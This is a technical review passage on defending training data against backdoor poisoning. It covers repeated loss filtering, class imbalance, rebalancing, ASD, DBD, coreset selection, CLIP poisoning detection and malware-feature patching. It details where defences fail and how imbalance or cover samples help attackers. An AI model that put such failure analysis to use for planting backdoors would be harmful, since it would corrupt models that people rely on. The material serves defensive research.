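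### Three rounds with two hard classes

In a worked example, a dataset has ten classes with 1,000 clean samples each, plus 100 poisoned samples whose loss is so low that the filter never removes them. In every round, the filter removes the 10% of clean samples with the highest loss, and two hard classes together account for 60% of the removals. No new data are added.

In the first round, the filter removes 1,000 clean samples, 300 from each hard class and 50 from each of the other eight. It removes 900 in the second round and 810 in the third. The hard classes shrink from 1,000 samples each to 700, then 430, then 187, while the other classes still have about 865 each. Both failures occur together, because poison also rises from 1.0% of the data to about 1.4%.

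If the attacker's target is one of the hard classes, the poison share changes much more within that class than it does overall. It starts at 9% of the class (100 of 1,100 samples) and ends at 35% (100 of 287).

Holding the hard classes' share of removals at 60% is a strong assumption. As these classes shrink, the filter must remove a growing fraction of them to maintain that share, from 30% in the first round to 39% in the second and 57% in the third. The assumption therefore builds in the feedback. The table shows results under variations of this assumption.

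| Hard classes' share of removals | Left in each hard class | Left in each other class | Poison share if a hard class is the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (no bias) | 729 | 729 | 12% |
| 40% | 458 | 797 | 18% |
| 60% | 187 | 865 | 35% |
| 70% | 52 | 898 | 66% |
| 80% | 0 | 911 | 100% |
| 60%, then 40%, then 20% | 439 | 802 | 19% |
| 60% at first, then a constant sixfold risk | 287 | 840 | 26% |

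In the last row, a clean sample from a hard class stays six times as likely to be removed as one from another class. The hard classes' share of the removals then falls to 44% by the third round. Even with this constant bias, each hard class loses more than 70% of its samples. The filter keeps 72.9% of all clean samples in every row, so an operator who looks only at overall retention could not tell a harmless case from one in which two classes disappear.

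New data help only under some filtering policies. If 1,000 new samples per class arrive in each round and the operator filters only those, every round adds 700 samples to each hard class and 950 to each of the others. The hard classes remain smaller, but the relative gap does not widen. If the operator instead refilters the whole pool each round, still removing 10% of it and taking 60% of the removals from the hard classes, each hard class peaks at about 1,300 samples in the third round and runs out in the eighth, while the others have more than 6,000 each. This is an extreme case, because by the seventh round the filter would have to remove 95% of the hard-class samples it scores. But it shows a drawback of refiltering the pool, which was the best way to stop poison from building up in the previous section.

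### How unequal classes help the attacker

Once filtering has made the classes unequal, later attacks may become easier. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, tested backdoor attacks and filters on unequal classes, although they created the imbalance beforehand by removing examples from balanced datasets. They measure imbalance by $\rho$, the size of the largest class divided by that of the smallest. In the worked example, $\rho$ rises from 1 to 4.6 in three rounds. In most of their tests, nine of the ten classes were equally small, and the attacker relabelled images from the small classes as the large one.

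With nine deliberately weak triggers on handwritten digits and 0.3% of the data poisoned, the ASR averaged 25% for equal classes, 31% at $\rho=10$ and 38% at $\rho=200$. With a stronger patch trigger and extreme imbalance, about 18 poisoned images were enough for an ASR above 95%. Lin and colleagues suggest that a model trained on unequal classes is already biased towards the largest one, and the trigger adds to that bias. Some of the increase may not come from the trigger, because such a model also assigns images without the trigger from the small classes to the large class more often.

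They also compared their own filter, RPP, with twelve earlier defences. The table shows how five of these filters performed against the patch attack on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives poison recall, then the share of all clean samples removed. SCALE-UP checks whether a prediction stays the same when the image's pixel values are multiplied.

| Filter | $\rho=1$ | $\rho=2$ | $\rho=100$ | $\rho=200$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
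| Spectral signatures | 93.1% / 5.6% | 55.6% / 1.2% | 29.7% / 5.3% | 0.1% / 0.0% |
| Activation clustering | 97.8% / 2.8% | 56.1% / 16.1% | 39.2% / 0.4% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| ABL | 86.4% / 3.9% | 23.6% / 2.6% | 0.0% / 0.2% | 0.0% / 0.2% |
| SCALE-UP | 100% / 19.3% | 95.8% / 44.0% | 90.7% / 45.3% | 67.3% / 54.1% |
| RPP | 98.5% / 5.9% | 96.7% / 3.2% | 100% / 9.2% | 83.3% / 14.3% |

Three of the older filters stopped detecting the poisoned data. SCALE-UP still detected most of it but also deleted about half of the clean data, because a model that is biased towards one class gives very consistent predictions for clean images too.

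The decline at $\rho=2$ matters most for repeated filtering because even a mildly biased filter could create that much imbalance in a few rounds. Imbalance may not be the only cause, though, because thinning out nine classes also shrinks the dataset, so the same poisoning rate means fewer poisoned images. Lin and colleagues say that a shortage of poisoned samples contributed to several of the failures, and that ABL sometimes isolated only two or three of them.

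### RPP and the limits of its guarantees

RPP tries to avoid class statistics by testing each sample separately. A strong trigger should keep its effect when random noise covers the image, while the prediction for a clean image should change more. The filter first trains a preliminary model on the unfiltered data. It then compares the model's class probabilities $p(x)$ with those for $J$ noisy copies of the image:

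$$\widetilde{\Delta P}(x)=\frac1J\sum_{j=1}^{J}\bigl\lVert p(x)-p(x+\epsilon_j)\bigr\rVert_\infty .$$

Each $\epsilon_j$ is random noise, and the double bars stand for the largest change in any class's probability. Three copies were enough in the experiments. A low value suggests that a sample may be poisoned. The operator computes the same value for $n$ images known to be clean and sets the threshold so that a fraction $\alpha$ of them fall below it. RPP removes every training sample at or below the threshold.

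Lin and colleagues limit the chance of removing a clean sample to $\alpha+1/(n+1)$, provided the sample behaves like the reference images. With their usual settings of $\alpha=0.05$ and $n=100$, that is about 6%. The filter often removed more, and in one test with these settings it removed 37% of the clean data. One likely reason is that the preliminary model has trained on the samples it scores but not on the reference images, so its predictions are more stable for the samples it has trained on.

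This limit also applies to the data as a whole, not to each class. At $\rho=200$, the nine small classes together make up only 4.3% of the data, so a filter could delete every clean sample in all nine and still stay within 6%. RPP may not do this, since predictions for rare classes are probably less stable, which would make RPP less likely to flag them. But Lin and colleagues don't break down clean deletions by class in their main results. They warn that unrepresentative reference images could make RPP's errors uneven, especially for small groups. A representative set of 100 would contain about four images from the nine small classes combined.

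RPP also comes with a certificate, a condition under which Lin and colleagues say that it is certain to catch a poisoned sample. The trigger $\delta$ must be large enough:

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2\ \ge\ \sigma\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_\delta-\zeta)-\Phi^{-1}(\overline{p_t})\bigr).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The model gives the target class a probability of $p_\delta$ when the trigger is present, and at most $\overline{p_t}$ when the image has noise but no trigger. $\zeta$ is an upper limit on the sample's score, and Lin and colleagues use the filter's threshold to estimate this limit.

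An operator cannot check this condition without knowing the trigger. The proof also appears to prove the converse of what a guarantee needs. It assumes that the score is no higher than $\zeta$ and derives the inequality, which would show that the samples RPP catches have large triggers, not that RPP catches the samples with large triggers.

The measured results are therefore a better guide than the certificate. Averaged over ten attacks on CIFAR-10, RPP's poison recall fell from 95% with equal class sizes to 59% at $\rho=200$, while the share of clean samples it removed rose from 9% to 13%. RPP also depends on a preliminary model that has already learned the backdoor. At $\rho=200$, its recall against the patch attack was 72% when that model had trained for 20 epochs and 84% after 100. If a backdoor leaks in slowly over many rounds, it may be some time before the preliminary model has learned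 it well enough for RPP to work.

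## Rebalancing the classes after filtering

If a filter removes more samples from some classes than from others, the operator can restore the balance during filtering or training. The standard tools come from research on long-tailed data, in which a few classes hold most of the samples, and were built to make up for a shortage of clean samples. After filtering, a small class may also contain poison that the filter missed, and giving the class more influence gives that poison more influence too.

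### Three methods, at three steps of a round

A per-class quota acts while the filter is choosing what to delete. Let $D_k$ be the samples labelled as class $k$, and $R$ the set that the filter keeps. The strict form deletes the same fraction $q$ of every class, starting with the highest suspicion scores:

$$|D_k\setminus R|=q\,|D_k|\quad\text{for every class }k.$$

Replacing the equals sign with $\le$ makes $q$ a maximum, so the filter may delete less. The spectral filter of Tran and colleagues has a strict quota, but it deletes the same number of samples from each class instead of the same fraction.

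Oversampling happens after filtering, when the training program draws samples for its batches. To raise a class from $n_c$ retained samples to $M$ per epoch, the program uses each retained sample $M/n_c$ times on average. Undersampling instead shrinks the large classes. Pang, Sun and colleagues (2024) note in *Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations* that undersampling may discard valuable information and that simple oversampling often leads to overfitting.

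Loss weights act within each training step, when the program computes the loss. With $N$ retained samples and $K$ classes, a common choice is

$$L=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_{y_i}\,\ell(x_i,y_i),\qquad w_c=\frac{N}{K\,n_c}.$$

The samples of each class then have a total weight of $n_c w_c=N/K$, so all classes count equally.

In the traffic-sign example, the filter kept 3,920 stop signs, 4,900 warning signs and 610 pictures labelled "speed limit", ten of which were poisoned. The weights are 0.80 for stop signs, 0.64 for warning signs and 5.15 for speed-limit signs. The operator cannot tell the ten poisoned pictures from the others, so they get a weight of 5.15 too, and together they count as much as 52 pictures of average weight.

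Only the quota keeps clean samples from being lost. Oversampling and loss weights are applied after filtering, so they can't bring those samples back. For example, showing 600 signs five times each doesn't add any new signs.

### What a quota costs

Suppose ten classes have 1,000 samples each, and 200 of the samples in one class are poisoned. A strict 10% quota deletes 100 samples from each class. Even if the filter ranks every poisoned sample as more suspicious than every clean one, 100 poisoned samples remain, or 11% of the remaining samples in that class. A global budget of 10% also deletes 1,000 samples in total, but it could remove all 200 poisoned ones.

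The table compares these rules with two others, again assuming a perfect ranking of poison above clean data.

| Rule | Poison left | Clean samples deleted | Most that one unattacked class could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% quota in every class | 100 | 900 | 100 |
| 20% quota in every class | 0 | 1,800 | 200 |
| Global 10% budget | 0 | 800 | 800 |
| Global 10% budget, ceiling of 30% per class | 0 | 800 | 300 |

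A strict quota removes all the poison only if $q$ is at least the poisoned share of the target class, and every other class then loses the same fraction. The last rule is a better compromise here because the filter can remove samples mainly from one class but can't delete most of that class. It fails if the attacker poisons more samples in the class than the ceiling allows the filter to remove. With 400 poisoned samples in the class, at least 100 would survive.

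When a model is retrained repeatedly, the result also depends on whether the quota applies to only the new data or the whole pool. If the same mix of samples arrives every round and the operator applies the strict 10% quota only to new data, 100 more poisoned samples enter the pool each time. If the operator applies it to the whole pool, the number of deletions grows with the pool. A perfect ranking would then leave 100 poisoned samples after the first round, 110 after the second, 39 after the third and none after the fourth. But no class could grow beyond 9,000 samples, however much clean data arrived. Real filters rank samples less accurately, and some poisoned samples may look clean on every pass.

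### What oversampling costs

Now suppose that filtering has left one class with 200 clean and 10 poisoned samples, while the other nine classes still have 1,000 each. Oversampling the small class to 1,000 uses each of its samples about 4.8 times per epoch, so the model trains on poisoned samples about 48 times per epoch instead of 10. If the class originally contained 100 poisoned samples, the filter had a poison recall of 90%, but the model now trains on poison as often as it would with a recall of 52% and no oversampling.

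Loss weights have much the same effect as oversampling. The small class gets a weight of 4.4 and the others 0.92, a ratio of 4.8. Undersampling every class to 210 samples would show the model only 10 poisoned samples per epoch, but they would make up 0.48% of the training data, the same share as the 48 poisoned samples after oversampling.

A model may learn less from seeing one poisoned picture five times than from seeing five different ones. Still, repetition can be enough. In federated experiments, Wang and colleagues built up backdoors from the same few images. Oversampling may also be riskier than an equivalent loss weight because it spreads the poison over more training steps, and Souly and colleagues suspect that the number of steps with poison matters. A weight increases the poison's effect without adding steps. None of the studies discussed here compared the two methods on filtered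 data.

### Adaptive dataset splitting

The clearest evidence on balanced selection comes from adaptive dataset splitting (ASD), a defence that uses it in one stage and stops using it in the next. Kuofeng Gao and colleagues published ASD in 2023 in *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*. It is now mainly a baseline for newer methods.

ASD keeps two pools of data, a clean pool $D_C$ and a polluted pool $D_P$. The network trains on both, but uses labels only from the clean pool:

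$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D_C}\ell_s(x,y)\;+\;\lambda\sum_{x\in D_P}\ell_u(x).$$

Here $\ell_s$ is the ordinary loss on labelled samples, $\ell_u$ is a loss that needs no labels, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. A poisoned picture in the polluted pool is still used for training, but without its false label.

The clean pool starts with ten samples per class that the operator knows to be clean, called seeds, and the polluted pool with the whole dataset. On CIFAR-10, training then has three stages:

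1. For 60 epochs, the clean pool grows slowly. Every five epochs, ASD raises its size by ten samples per class, choosing those with the lowest loss within each class. By the end, the pool holds only about 1,300 of the 50,000 images.
2. For the next 30 epochs, the clean pool takes the half of the whole dataset with the lowest loss, whatever the class.
3. For the last 30 epochs, ASD uses what its designers call a meta-split. It copies the network, trains the copy on all the data with labels for one epoch, and measures how far each sample's loss falls. The half with the smallest falls becomes the clean pool. ASD then discards the copy.

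If $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\theta'$ for the copy's, the score in the third stage is

$$s(x,y)=\ell(x,y;\theta)-\ell(x,y;\theta').$$

The meta-split recovers difficult clean samples, which a high-loss filter tends to delete. After the first two stages, both these samples and the poisoned ones have high losses. During one epoch of ordinary training, the network learns the trigger, so the losses of the poisoned samples fall to nearly zero, while the losses of the difficult clean samples fall much less. When Gao and colleagues left out this third stage, accuracy on CIFAR-10 reached only about 80%, compared with about 93% for the full method.

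ASD rebuilds its pools every epoch, so a sample can move back and forth between them. This happens within one training run on a fixed dataset.

### Selecting within classes or across them

The earlier defence DBD ignores class throughout. *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2022) keeps the labels of the 50% of samples with the lowest loss in the whole dataset. The aim is to keep as little poison as possible in the trusted half, rather than to separate poison from clean data exactly. DBD needs no seeds, because its first stage learns image features from all the data without labels. The selection depends heavily on that stage. When Huang and colleagues replaced it with ordinary supervised training, the ASR was at least 98% for all four attacks.

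ASD starts with only 100 labelled images, so its early losses are not very informative about most of the data. If it ignored class in the first stage, the first 100 images it added could all come from one easy class. Gao and colleagues tried ignoring class, and accuracy collapsed because the small clean pool became so unbalanced.

The reverse, selecting within each class in the second stage, let in more poison. With 20% of the data poisoned by a small patch, the backdoor attack succeeded, whereas standard ASD held the ASR to 0.9% with 93.6% accuracy. Class quotas help explain this. At that poisoning rate, CIFAR-10 has about 10,000 poisoned images in the target class and at most 5,000 genuine ones, so a rule that takes half of each class must accept at least 2,500 poisoned images, even with a perfect ranking. A rule that takes the same number from each class could in principle avoid them all,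 but only if the ranking is very accurate within a class that is mostly poison.

The two ablations support balancing a small set by class at the start of training and ignoring class once the set is large. But they measured overall accuracy, so they don't show how many clean samples each class kept in the second stage.

The next table gives clean accuracy and then ASR, averaged over six attacks. Five of them poisoned 5% of the data, and the sixth, a clean-label attack, poisoned a quarter of the target class.

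| Dataset | No defence | ABL | DBD | ASD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.2% / 99.4% | 88.7% / 2.1% | 91.5% / 17.0% | 93.3% / 1.1% |
| GTSRB | 97.4% / 99.9% | 95.9% / 0.6% | 90.8% / 33.4% | 97.0% / 0.1% |
| ImageNet subset | 80.0% / 90.1% | 80.2% / 0.5% | 82.0% / 18.4% | 82.7% / 0.3% |

DBD's averages come from four complete failures in 18 tests. In the other 14, its ASR was below 10%. One failure was against an attack that blends a pattern into ImageNet pictures. Huang and colleagues had reported an ASR of 0.2% when they tested DBD against a similar attack. In another failure, on CIFAR-10, DBD's clean pool contained at most 9.2% of the poison, or about 230 images, yet the ASR was 100%. ASD let in at most 1.1% of the poison from the same attack, and its ASR was 1.3%.

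### How much depends on the seeds

ASD's advantage depends on having enough clean seeds. With ten seeds in total, the ASR was above 99% for two of four attacks on CIFAR-10. With 50, it was between 2% and 10%, and with 100 it was below 2%.

With up to three poisoned seeds among the 100, the ASR stayed below 5% for all four attacks, but with four poisoned seeds it rose to about 99% for two of the attacks. An operator who picks seeds from an old training pool therefore needs to check them by hand. Growing the clean pool too quickly in the first stage also let in poison and could make the defence fail. If no clean seeds are available, 100 images from a different dataset can be used instead. With ImageNet images as seeds for CIFAR-10, accuracy was above 92% and the ASR was at most 3.5%.

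Time also matters to an operator who retrains often. On CIFAR-10, ASD took 2.8 hours, compared with 12.7 for DBD and 0.9 for ABL. In tests by Guo and colleagues, ASD also missed most of the poison from a patch attack when there was very little of it. The same can happen with repeated retraining, when each round adds a little new poison.

### Later methods drop the balance

Newer methods of this kind have moved away from equal selection. HARVEY (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2025) keeps only a minimum of 1% per class, and applies it to the suspect set instead of the clean one. Their next defence, described in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026), looks for a coreset, a subset of the data that can train a model almost as well as the whole. They deliberately left out class balancing to reduce the risk of including poison from the target class.

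Their score measures how unsure the model is about a sample over many epochs:

$$\text{CENT}(x)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\operatorname{norm}\Bigl(-\sum_{c}p_{\theta_t}(c\mid x)\log p_{\theta_t}(c\mid x)\Bigr).$$

The inner sum is the entropy of the model's prediction after epoch $t$. It is zero when the model assigns all the probability to one class and highest when it assigns every class the same probability. The function "norm" rescales each epoch's values to between 0 and 1. Entropy usually falls quickly for poisoned samples, so the method keeps the samples with high scores and trains a new model on them. In a preliminary test on CIFAR-10 with 5% poison, a coreset chosen this way from 40% of the data contained almost no poison. Choosing samples by their entropy at a single epoch was unreliable.

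The score alone did not stop more complex attacks, so Zhao and Wressnegger add a step in each epoch that partly unlearns the uncertain samples, which keeps their entropy high. They report that the full method stopped every attack they tried, with a negligible loss of accuracy.

They also advise against choosing samples that cover the whole dataset evenly, since full coverage makes the coreset more likely to include poison. But without balancing, a method that prefers uncertain samples probably keeps more of the hard classes and less of the easy ones, the reverse of what a high-loss filter does. The method also assumes that the model quickly becomes certain about poison, but Guo and colleagues showed that models can learn poison late when the attacker adds cover samples.

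### When the target class is rare

If filtering has shrunk the target class, rebalancing gives extra weight to the class that contains the poison. Pang and colleagues studied backdoors in datasets with unequal classes, including how a rebalancing method affects the backdoors. In their setup, nobody filters the data, and the attacker trains the model before giving it to the victim, so the attacker has more control than a data contributor would. They used a version of CIFAR-10 whose largest class is 50 times the size of its smallest, and chose target classes from the most common, middle and rarest thirds.

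They rebalanced the classes with logit adjustment, which adds an offset based on class frequency to the model's raw class scores during training. This method is related to loss weighting but differs from the $N/(Kn_c)$ formula. All the models, with or without logit adjustment, also used data augmentation designed for classes of unequal size. The table shows the ASR.

| Attack | Common target | Common target, adjusted | Rare target | Rare target, adjusted |
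|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger generated for each image, dirty-label | 93.5% | 74.8% | 93.9% | 97.5% |
| Slight warping (WaNet), dirty-label | 95.1% | 92.2% | 96.6% | 98.1% |
| Faint stripes, clean-label | 90.8% | 90.5% | 41.4% | 72.8% |
| Harder-to-recognise images with a patch, clean-label | 86.7% | 85.7% | 33.7% | 31.2% |

Without the adjustment, a rare target class hardly affected the dirty-label attacks but severely weakened the clean-label ones. Clean-label attackers can poison only images that already belong to the target class, and a rare class has few. Dirty-label attackers can relabel images from any class, so their poison can outnumber the rare class's genuine samples. Pang and colleagues suggest that this imbalance makes the link between trigger and target easier to learn.

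Rebalancing raised average clean accuracy by five to ten points for these four attacks, but it also raised the ASR for rare targets in three of them, most of all for the faint stripes. For common targets, it lowered the ASR or left it nearly unchanged. On a version of CIFAR-100 with milder imbalance, rebalancing changed the ASR for rare targets by only about one to three points.

A common target is not safe either, since Lin and colleagues found that imbalance also helps attackers who target the largest class.

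### When the extra weight helps

According to the formula for the loss weights, balancing should increase the poison's influence if the target class $t$ is smaller than average and reduce it if the class is larger. Let $p$ be the poison's share of class $t$. Without weights, poison makes up $p\,n_t/N$ of the training data. With them, its share of the total weight is $p/K$. Balancing therefore multiplies the poison's share by $N/(Kn_t)$, which is the class's own weight. The results for logit adjustment mostly fit this prediction.

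In the three-round example from the previous section, filtering left 187 clean samples in each of two hard classes and about 865 in each of the others. One of the hard classes also contained 100 poisoned samples. Rebalancing gives the hard class without poison a weight of about 4.0. All of that extra weight goes to clean data, so it should improve accuracy on that class without helping the attacker. The hard class with poison gets a weight of 2.6, which raises the poison's share from 1.4% of the data to 3.5% of the total weight.

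An operator can't identify the bad case from class sizes alone. Capping the weights reduces the risk. With a cap of 2, for example, no surviving poisoned sample could count more than twice, although the small classes would gain less. Adding verified clean samples is better where the operator can get them, because it lowers $p$ as well as enlarging the class. Adding 500 to the poisoned class would reduce the poison's share of the class from 35% to 13%, and its share of the total weight after balancing from 3.5% to 1.3%.

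## Dropping fewer samples, and alternatives to deletion

Rebalancing tries to repair a class after the filter has removed many of its samples. An operator can also prevent some of the damage by deleting fewer samples, selecting them differently, or altering suspect samples instead of deleting them. In the traffic-sign example, the filter deleted 490 pictures labelled "speed limit", 400 of them genuine. The methods below differ in what they would do with those 490 pictures.

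### How much to remove

Suppose a dataset of $n$ samples contains $m$ poisoned ones, and the filter deletes a fixed fraction $b$ of the samples, its budget. If $bn<m$, at least $m-bn$ poisoned samples remain, even if the filter ranks every sample correctly. If $bn>m$, the filter deletes at least $bn-m$ clean samples. With 10,000 samples and 100 poisoned ones, a budget of 0.5% leaves at least 50 poisoned samples, and a budget of 10% deletes at least 900 clean ones. Real rankings are imperfect, so an operator has to set the budget above the expected fraction of poisoned samples, but it is hard to know how far above.

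*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) studies CLIP, a method that trains a model to match images with captions, using 2.3 million image-caption pairs from the web. With a small patch as the trigger, poisoning about 230 pairs (0.01%) was enough for an ASR of 100%.

Their filter looks for images whose representations lie in a sparser region than those of their neighbours. It first trains a model on the unfiltered data, then compares each image with a random batch. If $d_k(q)$ is the distance from sample $q$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, and $N_k(q)$ is the set of its $k$ nearest neighbours, the simplest version of the score is

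$$s(q)=\frac1k\sum_{o\in N_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}.$$

With 0.01% poison, only about one in five batches of 2,048 images contains a poisoned image, so a poisoned image's neighbours are almost always clean and far away. The method therefore suits rare poison, unlike ABL and several other filters. If poison made up several per cent of the data, poisoned images would be each other's neighbours and look less isolated. At 10% poison, Huang and colleagues got much better results by raising $k$ from 16 to 256.

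They scored the pairs with a refined version of the formula, removed the 10% with the highest scores, and trained a new model on the rest.

| Trigger | Poison share | ASR before | ASR after removing 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.01% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Patch, clean-label | 0.07% | 95.0% | 0.0% |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 0.1% | 83.8% | 0.5% |
| Blended picture | 0.1% | 75.9% | 0.6% |
| Colour filter | 0.1% | 78.7% | 9.6% |
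| Three triggers, one target | 0.1% | 79.5% | 0.6% |
| Three triggers, several targets | 0.1% | 74.7% | 15.0% |

ImageNet accuracy changed by at most one percentage point from about 17%. At least 99% of the deleted pairs were clean, because the filter deleted 100 to 1,000 times as many pairs as were poisoned. Huang and colleagues found that removing 1% of pairs was enough for the patch trigger. They consider 5% enough for the other triggers, which seems optimistic, since two of the attacks still worked 10–15% of the time after the filter removed 10%.

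Even in the worst of these cases, the attack with several targets, the filter scored a random poisoned image higher than a random clean one 98.8% of the time. At that rate, up to about an eighth of the poison could still fall outside the top 10% of scores. Raising the deletion budget to catch it would also remove many thousands of clean pairs.

Some of the clean deletions were probably useful. Among the highest-scoring images, Huang and colleagues found placeholders reading "this image is no longer available" and 798 near-identical birthday cakes with the same caption, which had become an accidental backdoor. But images of any subject with few similar pictures also score higher, so the filter may delete genuine images of rare things. CLIP data have no class labels, so a per-class quota could not protect these images. When Huang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the model's features,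 average accuracy over seven datasets changed by less than a percentage point for six of eight attacks. For the attack with three triggers and one target, it fell by 3.1 points, and accuracy on food photographs fell from 54.4% to 47.1%. Huang and colleagues don't say which deletions caused these drops, and chance differences between training runs may explain part of them.

### Dropping samples with isolated gradients

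A sample's gradient describes how the model's weights would have to change to reduce the loss on that sample. In *Not All Poisons Are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) drop samples whose gradients are unlike those of the rest of their class. After a short period of ordinary training, their method picks a set of representative samples in each class and assigns every other sample to the representative with the most similar gradient. It drops representatives that have no other samples assigned to them, continues training, and repeats the search every few epochs. The number of representatives indirectly controls how many samples the method removes.

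This method is designed for attacks without a trigger, which make the model misclassify one particular test input. In these attacks, only some of the poisoned samples have much effect, and those tend to become isolated. Backdoor poison may not. A hundred stop signs with the same yellow square and the same false label probably push the weights in similar directions, so they would form a group and the method would not delete them. The clean samples most at risk of deletion are one-off cases, such as the only picture of a speed-limit sign covered in snow.

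### Keeping the samples the model is unsure about

Coreset selection accepts heavy deletion but tries to delete only samples that the model can do without. In the version by Zhao and Wressnegger, which scores samples by their cumulative entropy, the procedure is as follows:

1. Train on all the data for 10 epochs. Use the average entropy of correctly classified samples as a threshold, and count the samples above it. This count becomes the size of the coreset.
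2. For another 40 epochs, train on all the data, then partly unlearn the more uncertain samples and add each sample's new entropy to its running total.
3. Keep the samples with the highest totals, up to the chosen size, and train a new model on them.

The unlearning step trains the model towards softened labels. With ten classes and the usual setting, the target probability is 0.19 for the sample's own label and 0.09 for each other class. This keeps the model's confidence low on difficult clean samples and high on poison. An operator can also fix the coreset's size, for example at 40% of the data, instead of using a threshold.

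On CIFAR-10 with 5% poison, the method kept 54–58% of the dataset, so it deleted about 40% of the clean images. Average accuracy was still 94.4%, the same as without a defence. Across eight attacks, poison made up between 0% and 0.54% of the coreset, and the attack success rate averaged 1.8%.

The worst result came from AdapBlend, the attack with cover samples. About 150 of the 2,500 poisoned images survived, and the ASR was 5.7%. As its reliance on low-loss poison suggested, HARVEY is weak against this attack, with an ASR of 75.4% on CIFAR-10 and 96.7% on GTSRB. Adaptive dataset splitting, which needs clean seeds, had an ASR of 34.8% on CIFAR-10.

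The threshold in the first step mattered a great deal. When Zhao and Wressnegger included misclassified samples in the average, the threshold rose and the coreset shrank.

| Dataset | Share kept, standard rule | Accuracy / ASR | Share kept, stricter rule | Accuracy / ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 53.9% | 94.6% / 0.8% | 44.7% | 93.9% / 1.1% |
| GTSRB | 33.1% | 98.1% / 0.4% | 31.3% | 97.4% / 0.3% |
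| Tiny-ImageNet | 82.3% | 61.1% / 0.2% | 48.7% | 38.5% / 0.0% |

On Tiny-ImageNet, the stricter rule lowered accuracy by 23 points and added almost no protection. No single budget would have suited all three datasets, since two-thirds of GTSRB was dispensable but less than a fifth of Tiny-ImageNet was.

This method mostly drops easy, typical images. Zhao and Wressnegger report that the mix of classes in the CIFAR-10 coresets hardly changed from attack to attack. On GTSRB, whose classes differ in size, accuracy on the two hardest classes was about as high as with the full clean dataset, or higher. That is encouraging for rare classes, but the method may still drop some rare groups. If one city's speed-limit signs all carry the same maintenance sticker, the model may quickly become certain about them, just as it does about poison.

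The tests covered a single training run. If an operator permanently deleted everything outside the coreset each round, fewer than a fifth of the first round's clean images might remain after three rounds. Keeping the full pool and choosing a new coreset each round would avoid that loss, but the poison would also stay, and each selection would have to exclude it again. The attack success rate stayed below 5% when poison made up 1% of the data, but Zhao and Wressnegger did not test the much lower poison rates that can build up a backdoor over many rounds.

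### Isolating clusters in security data

Malware and network-traffic classifiers often use decision trees, which have no internal representations of the kind that spectral filters need. Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, therefore work with the input features. They assume that the attacker can add a trigger to harmless samples but can't change labels, so all the poison has the label "benign". Their method starts with data it has good reason to trust and gradually adds more:

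1. Use a small decision tree to find the most informative features. For network traffic, this reduces about 1,100 features to four, and for Windows files about 2,300 to 16.
2. Group the benign samples into clusters by these features. Poisoned samples should fall into the same few clusters because they share the trigger's values.
3. Train a model on the largest cluster and all the malicious samples. The largest cluster usually holds at least half of the data, and the poison should be elsewhere because attackers keep it scarce.
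4. Measure the model's average loss on each remaining cluster. Add the 5% of clusters with the lowest loss to the training set and train again.
5. Repeat until the training set contains 80% of the clusters. Treat the rest as suspect.

Poisoned clusters tend to come last because the model isn't trained on the trigger during the early passes. In one example with about 700 clusters, adding clean clusters to the training set hardly changed the loss on the poisoned cluster. That loss fell only when the poisoned cluster itself was added.

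The budget counts clusters rather than samples. If the largest cluster holds half of the benign samples and the others are about equally large, deleting the last 20% of clusters removes roughly 10% of the benign samples. The deleted samples are those least like the rest, such as a specialised engineering program or an unusual backup service. Severi and colleagues acknowledge that deletion may hurt the model on uncommon inputs. The method also removes only benign samples, so repeated deletion could make the classifier more likely to flag rare harmless software as malware.

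A second version of the method is designed to delete fewer samples. It measures how much the loss on each cluster falls when that cluster is added to the training set, and treats only clusters with unusually large falls as suspect. On network traffic, this raised the F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms into one measure, by up to 11 points, but the ASR remained relatively high. On Windows malware, the second version did at least as well as the fixed cut-off on average, with an ASR of 5.6–7.0% after deletion.

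### Patching compared with deletion

Severi and colleagues also tried patching suspect samples by replacing their most informative features with values drawn at random from accepted samples. Patching makes a poisoned sample harmless if it overwrites the trigger. An unusual clean program that gets patched still contributes most of its features to training.

The table compares the two treatments at the 80% cut-off. Each of the last two columns gives the ASR, the share of benign samples flagged as malicious, and the F1 score, all as percentages.

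| Data and poison share | ASR without defence | Deletion | Patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, 0.1% | 50.7 | 0.0 / 0.21 / 85.9 | 0.0 / 0.08 / 90.6 |
| Traffic, 0.5% | 85.8 | 6.5 / 0.04 / 94.8 | 11.0 / 0.05 / 93.2 |
| Traffic, 1% | 88.5 | 0.2 / 0.04 / 95.4 | 9.8 / 0.03 / 93.4 |
| Traffic, 2% | 85.8 | 0.0 / 0.18 / 87.1 | 9.3 / 0.05 / 92.6 |
| Traffic, 5% | 79.9 | 0.0 / 0.02 / 96.5 | 11.0 / 0.00 / 95.3 |
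| Windows files, 0.5% | 24.5 | 6.2 / 2.03 / 98.2 | 25.7 / 1.65 / 98.3 |
| Windows files, 1% | 34.3 | 7.0 / 2.08 / 98.2 | 25.1 / 1.64 / 98.3 |
| Windows files, 2% | 59.4 | 21.0 / 2.13 / 98.2 | 68.2 / 1.64 / 98.3 |

On network traffic, patching gave a better F1 score than deletion at only two of the five poison shares, where deletion had lowered the score to 86–87%. The main benefit of patching was therefore to prevent the worst losses. Patching usually left an ASR of about 10%.

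On Windows files, patching reduced false alarms by about a fifth, which matters to security vendors because each false alarm can block a customer's legitimate program. But it gave little protection against the backdoor, and at two of the three poison shares the ASR was higher than without any defence. The figures average only two runs for each of two attacks, so small differences may be due to chance. The protection was probably weak because the attacker and the defender rank features by different methods. Any trigger feature outside the patch stays in the sample, which is still labelled "benign".

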